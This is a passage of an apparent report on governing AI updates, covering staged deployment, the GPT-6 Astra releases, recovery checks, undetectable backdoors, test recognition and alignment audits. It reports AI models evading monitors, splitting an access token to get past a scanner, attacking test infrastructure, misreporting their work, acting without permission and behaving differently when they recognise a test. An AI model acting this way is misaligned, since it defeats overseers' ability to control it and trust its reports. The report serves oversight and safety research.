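| None | −0.10 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 0.25 | +0.15 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 0.25, measured as 0.05 | +0.15 | Not tested | 3,000 of 3,000 |

The plain rule failed suddenly because the bias pushed harmful changes from below the required 0.05 to well above it. The three campaigns in which it accepted nothing harmful probably contained no harmful changes, since chance alone would produce about three such campaigns in 3,000. In the last row, every change was harmful, and the reference sample revealed only a fifth of the bias because it was unrepresentative. The corrected rule therefore treated a loss of 0.10 as a gain of 0.10 and accepted the change.

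Lonkar makes clear that the simulation used invented numbers and no actual agent. It supports the narrow conclusion that more testing can't compensate for a biased evaluator unless someone has measured the bias on the right kind of task. In Lonkar's planning example, measuring the bias takes about 67,700 reference comparisons for each measure for the first proposed change, and more for later changes. At one comparison a minute, people would need over 1,100 hours to make 67,700 comparisons, so the method is practical mainly where a program can check the answers exactly.

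Lonkar's process also limits gradual decline. If an agent compares each change only with the previous version and tolerates a loss of 0.02 each time, ten changes could lower a protected ability by 0.20. Comparing every change with one fixed reference version keeps the total loss to 0.02. When the operator replaces the reference, the operator has to test the new one against the old and add any loss tolerated in that test to the limit. Three replacements with a tolerance of 0.01 each would raise the limit to 0.05.

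### Whether a system may approve low-risk changes to itself

The argument for approving minor changes automatically is that an agent may propose more of them than people can examine carefully, and automatic approval would leave reviewers time for the serious ones. Lonkar supports this and reserves human review for changes with a high impact or an unreliable evaluator. If a minor change proves bad, the operator can restore the previous configuration, provided the agent has done nothing irreversible in the meantime.

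The argument depends on recognising a low-risk change beforehand. Lonkar's examples of low-impact changes include a wording change that leaves permissions and tools unchanged. But even a short change to a standing instruction can affect every answer a system gives. The edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 was a wording change, and so were the instructions behind its antisemitic posts two months later. In April 2026, a one-line instruction about answer length made Claude Code worse, even though Anthropic's engineers had tested the instruction for weeks.

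An agent that classifies its own changes could label a serious one as minor because of an error, a planted memory or a tendency that training rewarded. The operator should therefore define the categories in advance, and a separate program that the agent can't alter should apply them. That program can also hold the signing key, so that the agent can't install a change the program hasn't approved. The agent also shouldn't control the evaluator, the logs or the stop mechanism, because it could use any of them to hide or protect a bad change.

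With these limits, automatic approval is defensible for a short list of changes whose effects are narrow and easy to measure. A company might let its support agent change the order in which it searches two internal manuals, since a program can check whether the agent still finds the right page. But a person should approve any change to the instructions the agent reads before every conversation.

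## Staged deployment and updates to critical functions

An update can be faulty even after the right people have approved it. Staged deployment limits the damage by releasing a change to growing shares of users or uses, with a check before each increase. It doesn't catch every fault. Anthropic released its 2025 changes to small canary groups first and still missed three bugs. How much a stage can reveal depends on its size and length, who takes part, and what the operator measures.

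### Five ways to release a change by degrees

In shadow running, the new version receives copies of real requests, but users see only the old version's answers. The operator compares the two sets of answers and discards the new ones. This is the safest way to test on real requests because the new version's bad answers never reach users. It works poorly for long conversations because the user's later messages respond to the old version's answers. If the system is an agent, the operator has to disable the new version's tools, or both versions may carry out the same action, such as paying an invoice.

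In a canary release, the new version first goes live for a small group of users. The operator typically picks 1% of users at random and watches for errors and complaints.

An A/B test also assigns users at random, but does so to compare two versions on chosen outcomes. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is good evidence that the update caused it. The test can't detect changes that nobody measured, which is how GPT-4o's sycophantic update could look good before release.

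In a release by rings, the operator updates defined groups in a fixed order. A company might start with its own staff, then add volunteers, ordinary customers, and finally the customers whom a failure would harm most. The groups differ on purpose, so success in one ring is only weak evidence about the next.

The last form limits access to vetted users, such as organisations whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Providers usually do this to keep a dangerous ability away from people who would misuse it.

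| Form | What it reveals best | What it tends to miss | What should halt the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Crashes, delays and changed answers | Users' reactions and the effects of actions | An answer that would have caused serious harm |
| Small first group | Common faults in real use | Rare or slow faults | A serious failure, or an error rate above a set limit |
| A/B test | Differences in the chosen outcomes | Everything else | A worse safety result, even if users prefer the new version |
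| Rings | Faults tied to particular equipment or work | Faults that only later rings would meet | A serious fault that nobody has explained |
| Vetted access | What skilled people can make the system do | The problems of ordinary users | Misuse, a stolen account or a way around the safeguards |

The operator should write down these limits before the stage begins, because a team that has seen the results and has a launch date to meet can excuse almost any result.

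### How many uses it takes to see a rare fault

Suppose a fault appears in a share p of uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For that chance to reach 95%, (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3. When p is small, the bottom is about −p. So

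n ≈ 3 / p

A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000 uses to find with 95% confidence. Conversely, after n uses without a failure, an operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

Monitoring rarely detects every occurrence of a fault. If a fault occurs with probability p per use and monitoring detects a share s of occurrences, the operator needs about 3/(p × s) uses to have a 95% chance of detecting it at least once. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses and monitoring that detects one occurrence in ten, that is about 3 million uses.

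A large service can reach these numbers, but a small one may never collect enough uses. A service that handles 10 million uses a day and sends 1% of them to the new version collects 300,000 in three days and 3 million in a month. The wait is worthwhile because a full release would produce about 100 cases of the fault every day.

Seeing a fault once doesn't show that the update caused it, because the old version may fail in the same way. The operator would need about 2.4 million scored uses of each version to tell a failure rate of two in 100,000 from one in 100,000, based on the earlier formula for comparing versions.

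### Faults that the calculation misses

The 3/p rule fails for a backdoor whose trigger doesn't occur during the stage, because p is then zero and more uses don't help. A coding model that writes insecure code only when the prompt mentions 2027 could pass every stage of a release in 2026. An attacker who knows the release schedule can choose a trigger that won't appear until the last stage is over.

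Staged deployment can also miss slow harms, because the rule counts uses and these harms depend on how long one person has used the system. After three days, a new version may have handled 300,000 conversations, but nobody will have relied on it for a month. An operator can partly correct for this by keeping a small random group on the old version for several months after the release and comparing them with users of the new version over time. This isn't possible when the old version is unsafe.

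Early users may also differ from later ones. Suppose a fault spoils one in 1,000 answers in Welsh, and 1% of ordinary requests are in Welsh. The fault then affects one request in 100,000. If the first group is the company's Californian staff, who write in Welsh once in 10,000 requests, the fault affects only one of their requests in 10 million, and finding it would take 30 million uses instead of 300,000.

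Repeated requests from the same person aren't independent either. Anthropic's 2025 routing bug tended to send the same users to the wrong servers repeatedly. If a fault depends on the account, 300,000 requests from 1,000 people are closer to 1,000 independent trials than to 300,000.

### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, first internally and then externally. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff could not use an Astra model until it had passed a set of alignment tests. OpenAI then restricted the model's use for a period before making it widely available within the company as a coding agent.

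OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of that size is useful for finding faults that occur once in a few thousand tasks, but it has only about a 42% chance of including at least one case of a fault that occurs once in 100,000. The tasks also came from OpenAI's own work, not its customers'.

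On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model, given suitable tools and access, can discover new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a person directing each step. OpenAI then released the model with separate limits on when people could use it and what they could do with it.

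| Stage | Who had access | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | OpenAI's staff, restricted at first | Use Astra for internal work under monitoring |
| From 3 September | Selected organisations | Use Astra before the public |
| Over the following days | Paying ChatGPT customers and developers | Use Astra with its public safeguards |
| On a separate track | A small group of testers, with approved defenders to follow | Advanced cybersecurity work |

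The selected organisations belonged to Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, said the launch version would review code for security holes and help repair them but would refuse to write a working demonstration of an attack.

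Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI accepted that these limits would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses. The company also warned that its monitoring might interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security. A ChatGPT or Codex user might then have to review the flagged action before continuing, while a task running through the API would stop.

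### Limiting misuse and finding faults

OpenAI's plan for Astra distinguished the danger of malicious people using the model from the danger of the model itself taking unauthorised actions. Vetting users addresses the first but does much less about the second, because an honest security engineer can start an agent that then exceeds its task.

Vetted users are also a poor sample for finding ordinary faults, because they are few and expert, and some use a version with different safeguards from the public one. A random 1% of customers would be a better sample but would include some of the people vetting is meant to exclude. A provider worried about both misuse and ordinary faults therefore needs two kinds of stage, one that gives vetted users access to the dangerous abilities and one that releases the ordinary version, with those abilities blocked, to a random first group.

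OpenAI released the ordinary version to paying customers within days of giving the first organisations access. Its two safety posts on the launch give no minimum number of uses or maximum failure rate for the first stage, so outsiders can't tell whether the wider release depended on the first stage's results or only followed a schedule.

OpenAI relied mainly on alignment training, tests and monitoring to guard against unauthorised actions. One test gave models very hard security tasks and deliberately left surrounding infrastructure that they could attack instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of the tests that simulated a benchmark, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

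Outside results support this caution. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks. Astra could therefore do better than its predecessor in one set of tests and worse in another.

OpenAI monitored all tool use by Astra's customers, which gave it a chance to find faults after release. But it also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers instructed it to. Such a change matters for staging because it lowers s, the share of faults that monitoring detects. If s fell from one in two to one in ten, the number of uses needed to find a one-in-100,000 fault would rise from 600,000 to 3 million.

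### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had cancelled the release. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model was better than its predecessor at persisting with difficult tasks but worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes continued without asking permission, even using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

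Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the two results as a trade-off, since a model that persists through obstacles is also more likely to push past a limit. An A/B test that measured only completed tasks might have favoured GPT-6.1 for the same persistence that made it unsafe. Internal tests led OpenAI to stop the model before any customer received it. The company planned to investigate the cause while refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

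The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. This release was less gradual than Astra's in September. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reports that subscribers to several paid plans had access at launch, although administrators had to enable the model for employees in companies and educational institutions. Approved cyber defenders stayed on earlier versions for the time being.

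GPT-6.2 still had some of the problem that had helped to stop GPT-6.1. Its system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles, such as a missing file it needed, out of its reports. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that made such omissions less common, and released the model. The comparison suggests that OpenAI decides whether to release a model by judging how severe its problems are and what remedies are available, rather than by requiring that no safety measure get worse.

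### The CrowdStrike failure

A function is critical if a wrong output or an outage can injure people or stop an essential service. The best-known example of a faulty update disrupting such functions involved conventional software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to customers of Falcon, a program that monitors computers for attacks. Falcon runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, where an error can stop the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million computers. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, banks and hospitals relied on them.

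CrowdStrike's August 2024 root cause analysis traced the crash to a new file that made Falcon look for a 21st input when the program supplied only 20. An automatic checker, which had its own bug, had passed the file.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it classed this file as content, which it used to describe new kinds of attack quickly, and sent it to everyone at once. The fault crashed nearly every suitable machine that loaded it, so p was close to 1, and releasing the file to a few dozen machines first would have revealed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike later began to stage this content too. An AI operator makes the same mistake if it releases a new model in stages but changes a prompt or filter for every user at once.

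CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet loaded it, but many of the crashed machines failed again each time they started, before they could download the correction. Staff had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file, often by hand, and encrypted machines could also require a recovery key. A rollback for a critical function therefore has to work on a system that has already failed. A hospital robot, for example, needs a copy of its previous software on board and a separate program that can load it without a network.

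### Rules for medical devices, vehicles and industrial systems

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without submitting a new application for each one. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

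UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, covers software updates to vehicles, whether or not they involve AI. The EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. Authorities approve the type of vehicle and also audit the manufacturer's whole system for managing updates.

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as those in a power station or waterworks. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

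| | FDA change control plan | UN Regulation 156 | CISA and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The maker tests each change against criteria in the plan | The maker checks compatibility and effects on safety and on approved features | The operator tests AI away from live equipment first |
| Approval | The FDA authorises the plan, and the maker then approves changes within it | An authority certifies the update process and reviews changes that affect the vehicle's approval | The operator decides and stays responsible for safety |
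| Monitoring | The maker follows the monitoring arrangements in the plan | The maker records versions and updates, and the user learns whether an update succeeded | The operator watches the AI's behaviour and keeps people involved in decisions |
| Reversal | The statute has no general requirement for rollback | After a failed or interrupted wireless update, the vehicle restores the old version or enters a safe state | The operator keeps a way to bypass the AI and run the process without it |

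The three approaches leave different gaps. The vehicle regulation has the firmest requirement for reversal, but it covers only updates that fail to install. If a driving assistant installs correctly but brakes too late, the requirement does not apply, and the manufacturer would have to fix the problem with another update or a recall.

The FDA's approach addresses performance more directly, because a change that misses the plan's criteria can't be released under that plan. The 2022 law behind these plans lets the agency require labelling, performance standards, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended, but it doesn't mention restoring an earlier version. A manufacturer can include a rollback in its plan, and a hospital would be wise to ask for one.

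CISA and its partners take the most cautious of the three approaches, which is also the least enforceable. They focus mainly on how operations run without the AI. They advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in these settings, and want operators to cover AI failures in their existing safety and incident procedures.

### An experiment with staged upgrades

None of these rules specifies how much each stage contributes. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (April 2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues measured this with a simulated robot arm that could grasp, align and place objects. For each of these three skills, they prepared six good upgrades and eight faulty ones, 42 in all. Some faulty upgrades were incompatible with the rest of the system, and others required too many permissions, behaved worse or made recovery harder.

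One version of the robot never changed, and another installed every upgrade immediately. The third put each upgrade through compatibility checks, sandbox trials and shadow running before activating it, then monitored it and rolled it back if necessary. The table gives the results after six rounds, averaged over 15 runs.

| Approach | Tasks completed | Unsafe activations | Policy violations |
|---|---|---|---|
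| No upgrades | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Immediate upgrades | 72.9% | 60.0% | 28.2% |
| Staged upgrades | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The initial checks accepted all 18 good upgrades and blocked 18 of the 24 faulty ones. Later stages caught the other six. Shadow running accounted for 40% of all detections before activation, and only shadow running found upgrades that retried an action too often, a fault that depended on live timing.

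When the researchers removed shadow running, 6.2% of activations became unsafe, compared with 10.4% without later monitoring and 12.5% without the sandbox. They calculated these figures from recorded runs instead of repeating the whole experiment, although repeats of two variants on five runs agreed within two percentage points.

Qin and colleagues also show how a faulty version can pass a canary release. In their example, a new grasping skill grips 40% harder and skips a check that the object is aligned. It works faster and succeeds more often, so an operator watching only speed and errors would extend it to more robots. But near-accidents and other anomalies rise from 5% to 18%, and the rollback procedure depends on the skipped check. An operator therefore has to measure anomalies as well as success, and test the rollback along with the upgrade.

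Staging reduced the benefit of upgrades more than the paper's conclusion suggests. Immediate upgrades raised task completion by 7.4 percentage points over no upgrades, while staged ones raised it by only 1.9. The difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.094), but Qin and colleagues accept that it may be real. In another test, the system caught every faulty upgrade at all three levels of caution but had an error rate of 54% to 64%. The paper labels these errors false accepts, but since no faulty upgrade got through, they make sense only as good upgrades that the system rejected.

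Rollback succeeded in only 79.6% of attempts when the researchers disturbed the robot's sensors, timing or surroundings after an upgrade, even though a simulator can restore an earlier state instantly. A real arm might be holding something and would have to move to a safe position before rolling back. The researchers also planted the faults themselves and designed the checks around the same four kinds of fault. The descriptions of the method and results give different numbers of runs and rounds. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the stages catch different faults, but not that any real system would have no unsafe activations.

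### A triage tool in a hospital

Suppose an emergency department uses an AI tool that reads a nurse's notes and measurements and suggests one of five levels of urgency. The department sees 200 patients a day. The supplier offers version 5 to replace version 4, under a change control plan that the FDA has authorised.

The hospital begins with four weeks of shadow running. Version 5 rates all 5,600 patients, but nurses see only version 4's suggestions. Senior nurses review every case in which the two versions disagree. If they find no dangerous mistake by version 5, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about one in 1,900 on the rate of such mistakes. This bound applies only to mistakes the review can find, which excludes cases where both versions give a patient the same low rating, because nurses review only disagreements.

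In the first live stage, version 5 advises on adults at one desk during weekday shifts, about 50 patients a day. Each nurse records a judgement before seeing the tool's suggestion, so a bad suggestion can't influence the judgement. Children and night patients stay on version 4 until a later stage, because the first stage provides no evidence about them.

The hospital sets two stopping rules in advance. It stops at once if version 5 rates a patient who needs immediate treatment two or more levels too low, even if the nurse corrects the rating in time. It also stops if the tool rates six or more patients in any block of 100 one level too low. Version 4 makes this error for 2% of patients. An equally good new version would reach six errors in about 1.5% of blocks, while one with an 8% error rate would do so in 82%. Over ten blocks, or 1,000 patients, an equally good version has about a 14% chance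 of an unnecessary stop. The hospital accepts this risk because a stop causes little disruption while version 4 and enough staff are available.

Staff are the main fallback. A nurse takes four minutes to triage a patient with the tool and six without it. At the busiest time, 15 patients arrive in an hour, which requires 60 minutes of nursing time with the tool and 90 without it. The hospital therefore needs paper forms and a second trained nurse who can reach the desk within minutes. The department also runs one shift a month without the tool so that its nurses don't lose the skill.

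Any nurse at the desk can switch version 5 off. The shift leader then restores version 4 with its own settings, or continues on paper if the system won't start. Changing the version doesn't correct the queue, so a nurse reassesses everyone still waiting with a rating from version 5. Doctors review the records of patients who have already gone home and call back any who may have been underrated.

The hospital can't find very rare errors on its own. At 200 patients a day, it would take about four years to see 300,000. Fifty similar hospitals that shared their results would reach that number in a month, so the supplier should collect those results centrally and be able to pause the update everywhere.

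### Urgent fixes and the risk to the first group

The main objection to staging is that it delays security fixes. While the first group tries a fix, everyone else remains exposed, and attackers can study the fix to find the weakness it closes and attack those who haven't received it. CrowdStrike had a serious reason to send its files quickly.

An operator can compare the risk of releasing a faulty fix with the risk of delaying a good one. Suppose 10,000 machines need a fix, and there is a 1% chance that it disables every machine that installs it. Releasing it to all of them at once disables an expected 100 machines. A four-hour trial on 100 machines first reduces that to one, if the trial reveals the fault. The delay is worthwhile as long as attackers compromise fewer than about 25 machines an hour during the trial, assuming that a compromised machine is as bad as a disabled one. If the attack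 spreads faster, the operator should skip the trial or shorten it.

The CrowdStrike case suggests that a short stage is often enough to catch the worst installation faults, since these appear almost immediately. An operator can also close the dangerous route at once, for instance by disabling a tool, and then release the permanent repair in stages. This works only if the temporary measure is simple enough to reverse quickly and people can do without the tool. In a critical function, whether they can do without it depends on the fallback.

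Restricting access can delay security work in another way, because defenders have to wait for Astra's advanced abilities, which could help them find flaws. Vetting defenders before the launch shortens that delay, whereas releasing the abilities to everyone would also help attackers.

The other objection is that the first group bears a risk for everyone else's benefit. But someone has to use a new version first, and a full release exposes everyone to the same fault. The first group also gets closer monitoring and a faster rollback than later users. These replies are weaker if people in the first group don't know about the test or can't refuse it. In the triage example, an unconscious patient can't know about the test or refuse it, so the hospital has to reduce the risk itself by having a nurse judge every case independently.

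An operator would usually choose a first group that can withstand a failure, such as a large hospital with spare staff. That protects patients but makes the early users less representative. A rural hospital with a single night nurse may have problems that never occur at the large one. The supplier could include a few rural hospitals like this in the second stage and pay for an extra nurse on each shift until the stage ends.

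## How to verify that a system has recovered

Before staged deployment begins, someone has to decide that the repaired system is fit to return to service. That decision rests on four claims: the files are the intended ones, the environment they run in is clean, the known fault is gone, and no related hidden fault remains. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an operator can prove one while another is false.

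### The evidence for each claim

Suppose the retailer whose refund assistant contained a backdoor decides to restore version 2, which it released before the known tampering. To show that the files are the intended ones, it recalculates each file's fingerprint and compares it with a record that the attacker couldn't reach. It has to check the prompt, filters, settings and tool code as well as the weights, and it has to do this on the machines that answer customers, because a correct copy in storage doesn't prove that a server has loaded it.

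A match is close to conclusive evidence that the files are the ones the retailer recorded, since two different files practically never have the same fingerprint. But like a valid signature, a match doesn't show that the files are harmless, because somebody may have poisoned version 2's training data before the retailer made the record.

The surroundings are everything the model depends on or leaves behind, including machines, accounts, keys, network routes, document stores and agents' memories. The retailer can rebuild the machines from trusted copies, replace the keys, compare the list of accounts with the list of staff, and ask specialists to try to break in. This evidence is weaker than a fingerprint because the retailer is searching for something that could be anywhere. In July 2026 OpenAI's responders blocked the flaw they knew about, but agents escaped through another flaw within about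 a day of the restart. A clean network is also no evidence about what training has put into the weights.

To check that the known fault is gone, testers repeat the requests that provoked it enough times to make a lucky pass unlikely. A fault that used to appear in 20% of attempts has about a 4% chance of not appearing in 14 attempts if it remains unfixed, while one that appeared in 1% of attempts needs about 300 for similar confidence. Testers should also run the same requests on the quarantined faulty version. If that version passes too, the requests no longer provoke the fault and can't show whether the repair worked.

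OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a return to service that relied on evidence of this kind. The company had paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods because the model kept finding ways around its restrictions. In one case, a scanner blocked it for using an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token.

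OpenAI added more alignment training and a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions. It then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access.

The replay mainly tested whether the monitor would catch the misbehaviour, not whether the model had stopped misbehaving. OpenAI gives no counts and acknowledges that the model might not repeat an action in a replay, because of randomness and imperfections in the reconstructed tasks. One of the low-severity cases was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage only because it timed out, so a stricter assessment would have rated the command by what it was meant to do.

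OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. During those weeks, agents in its research environment had broken into Hugging Face, which OpenAI was just learning. A clean record for one model in one setting is therefore weak evidence about other models at the same company.

A system can pass all of these checks and still contain a related fault that nobody has looked for. For example, the retailer's attacker might have planted a second phrase that makes the assistant reveal customers' addresses. Testers would have to search for this fault without knowing what it does or which request triggers it.

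### What clean tests leave open

The 3/p rule for finding rare faults also limits what an operator can conclude from a clean result. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A service that handles a million requests a day could still produce up to 300 faults a day, or 600 if the grader catches only half of them. The operator would need three million clean tests to lower that limit to one fault a day, even with a perfect grader.

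The tests also have to be new to the model. Suppose a model fails three of 10,000 tests, the developer trains it on those three, and it then passes all 10,000. The developer has corrected three answers, and the model may have simply memorised them. Testers need requests that the developer didn't use in the repair before they can apply the rule again.

Above all, the limit applies only to requests like those tested. Suppose 1% of a service's requests are in a language missing from the tests, and the system answers one in ten of them wrongly. That language alone then causes 1,000 faults a day, more than three times the limit. Similarly, 10,000 tests without the odd phrase can't show whether the retailer's backdoor is still there.

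Single-prompt tests can also miss failures that develop over several messages. In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that such tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may answer the first request properly but give harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context. Testing it on ten thousand single questions doesn't establish an upper limit on how often that happens.

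Companies often leave out the number of tests, so nobody else can do this calculation. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests and that Astra never did, but it didn't say how many tests it ran. Four independent tests without an attempt would be enough to distinguish Astra from Sol, but showing that Astra's rate is below 1% would take about 300. The result is therefore good evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor in this situation, but weak evidence about how rarely it misbehaves.

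### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect in a practical amount of time. The proof relies on assumptions that cryptographers widely accept but have not proved.

One of their constructions works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature made with the trainer's secret key, in which case it gives the answer the trainer wants. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs can't find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the model without the backdoor, because that would mean forging a signature. Someone who can inspect the model's internals might still notice the part that checks signatures.

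Another kind of backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who examines all the weights and training data, but it applies to much simpler models. In a method called random Fourier features, the trainer draws random numbers, uses them to transform the data, and fits a model to the result. A dishonest trainer draws the numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Anyone who knows the direction can change the model's answer by altering an input very slightly. An inspector could tell the two distributions apart only by solving a problem related to those behind some modern encryption.

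The theorem concerns a trainer who controls the training process. An outsider who slips 250 documents into the training data has much less control, so the theorem doesn't show that every attacker can make an undetectable backdoor. It also doesn't show that such backdoors are common. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the inspection-proof version only for models far simpler than today's language models.

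Even so, the theorem undermines any promise to certify an arbitrary model by examining it. If the trainer may have been dishonest, an operator needs evidence about the training, such as complete records or a repeat by someone the operator trusts. The operator may also be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe cases in which adding random noise to the inputs and averaging the answers does this.

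### Models that recognise a test

A hidden fault can also go unnoticed because the model behaves better when it detects a test. In 2025 Needham and colleagues had several models classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as coming from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI in 2025 to measure how models' behaviour changes when they recognise that they are being tested. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to consider rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding information that a user needed, fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

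But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took covert actions less often if they believed they were being tested and more often if they didn't. So some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognizing tests, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4%.

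The problem had grown by early 2026. Apollo found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial further experiments.

If a model can recognise tests, fewer of them provide evidence about its behaviour in use. Suppose a repaired model recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those whether or not the repair worked. Only 2,000 of 10,000 clean tests then provide that evidence. The upper limit on the fault rate rises from 0.03% to 0.15%, or up to 1,500 faults a day for a service that handles a million requests a day.

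OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often a model recognises tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is useful, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Researchers can also look for recognition in the model's internal activity, or build tests from recorded real tasks, as OpenAI did in its replay. Realistic tests are harder to recognise, but testers must still prevent the model from sending real emails or payments, and those restrictions can reveal that it is being tested.

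### Alignment audits and backdoor scanners

An alignment audit is a search for a model's hidden aims or harmful tendencies, in which auditors follow up whatever looks suspicious instead of running a fixed list of tests. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on a model they had trained to pursue a particular objective, which was to exploit errors in the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned to associate chocolate with higher scores from these programs. They also trained it not to reveal its objective.

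Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three that found it had access to the weights and training data, and used searches of the data, analysis of the model's internal activity and unusual prompts. The fourth team failed; it could only send requests and read the answers. An operator that rents its model has the same limited access as the fourth team unless the provider grants it more.

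Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, still less than half.

*AuditBench*, a set of 56 models released in 2026, covers more kinds of fault. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and denies it when asked directly. Models that had learned the behaviour from documents were much easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. AI auditors did best with tools that generated many different prompts, and these tools don't require access to the weights. This differs from the human teams' experience, so full access is useful mainly to auditors who know how to use it.

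The four-team experiment and *AuditBench*'s success rates do not show how often an audit raises a false alarm, because every target had a fault to find. Auditors who know a fault exists may also search longer than auditors of a real system, which may have none.

Backdoor scanners are narrower and more automatic. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published one that works even when the investigator doesn't know the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Because models tend to memorise poisoned examples, the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then searches them for phrases that cause unusual patterns in the model's internal activity and outputs. It ranks these phrases as possible triggers for an investigator to try.

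The researchers recovered working triggers from models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights and reported few false alarms. The scanner needs access to the weights, so customers of a closed model can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it would work fairly well on the retailer's backdoor, which always approves the refund. A backdoor that adds a different subtle security hole to each program would be much harder to find. The scanner also isn't designed to find faults that have no trigger, such as the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

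All these success rates come from tests on faults that researchers planted, usually by fine-tuning. Faults that arise by accident during training, or that a skilled attacker hides with these tools in mind, may be harder to find. Audits and scanners still improve on ordinary tests because they can find faults that nobody has described in advance.

### How much a clean audit should change the estimate

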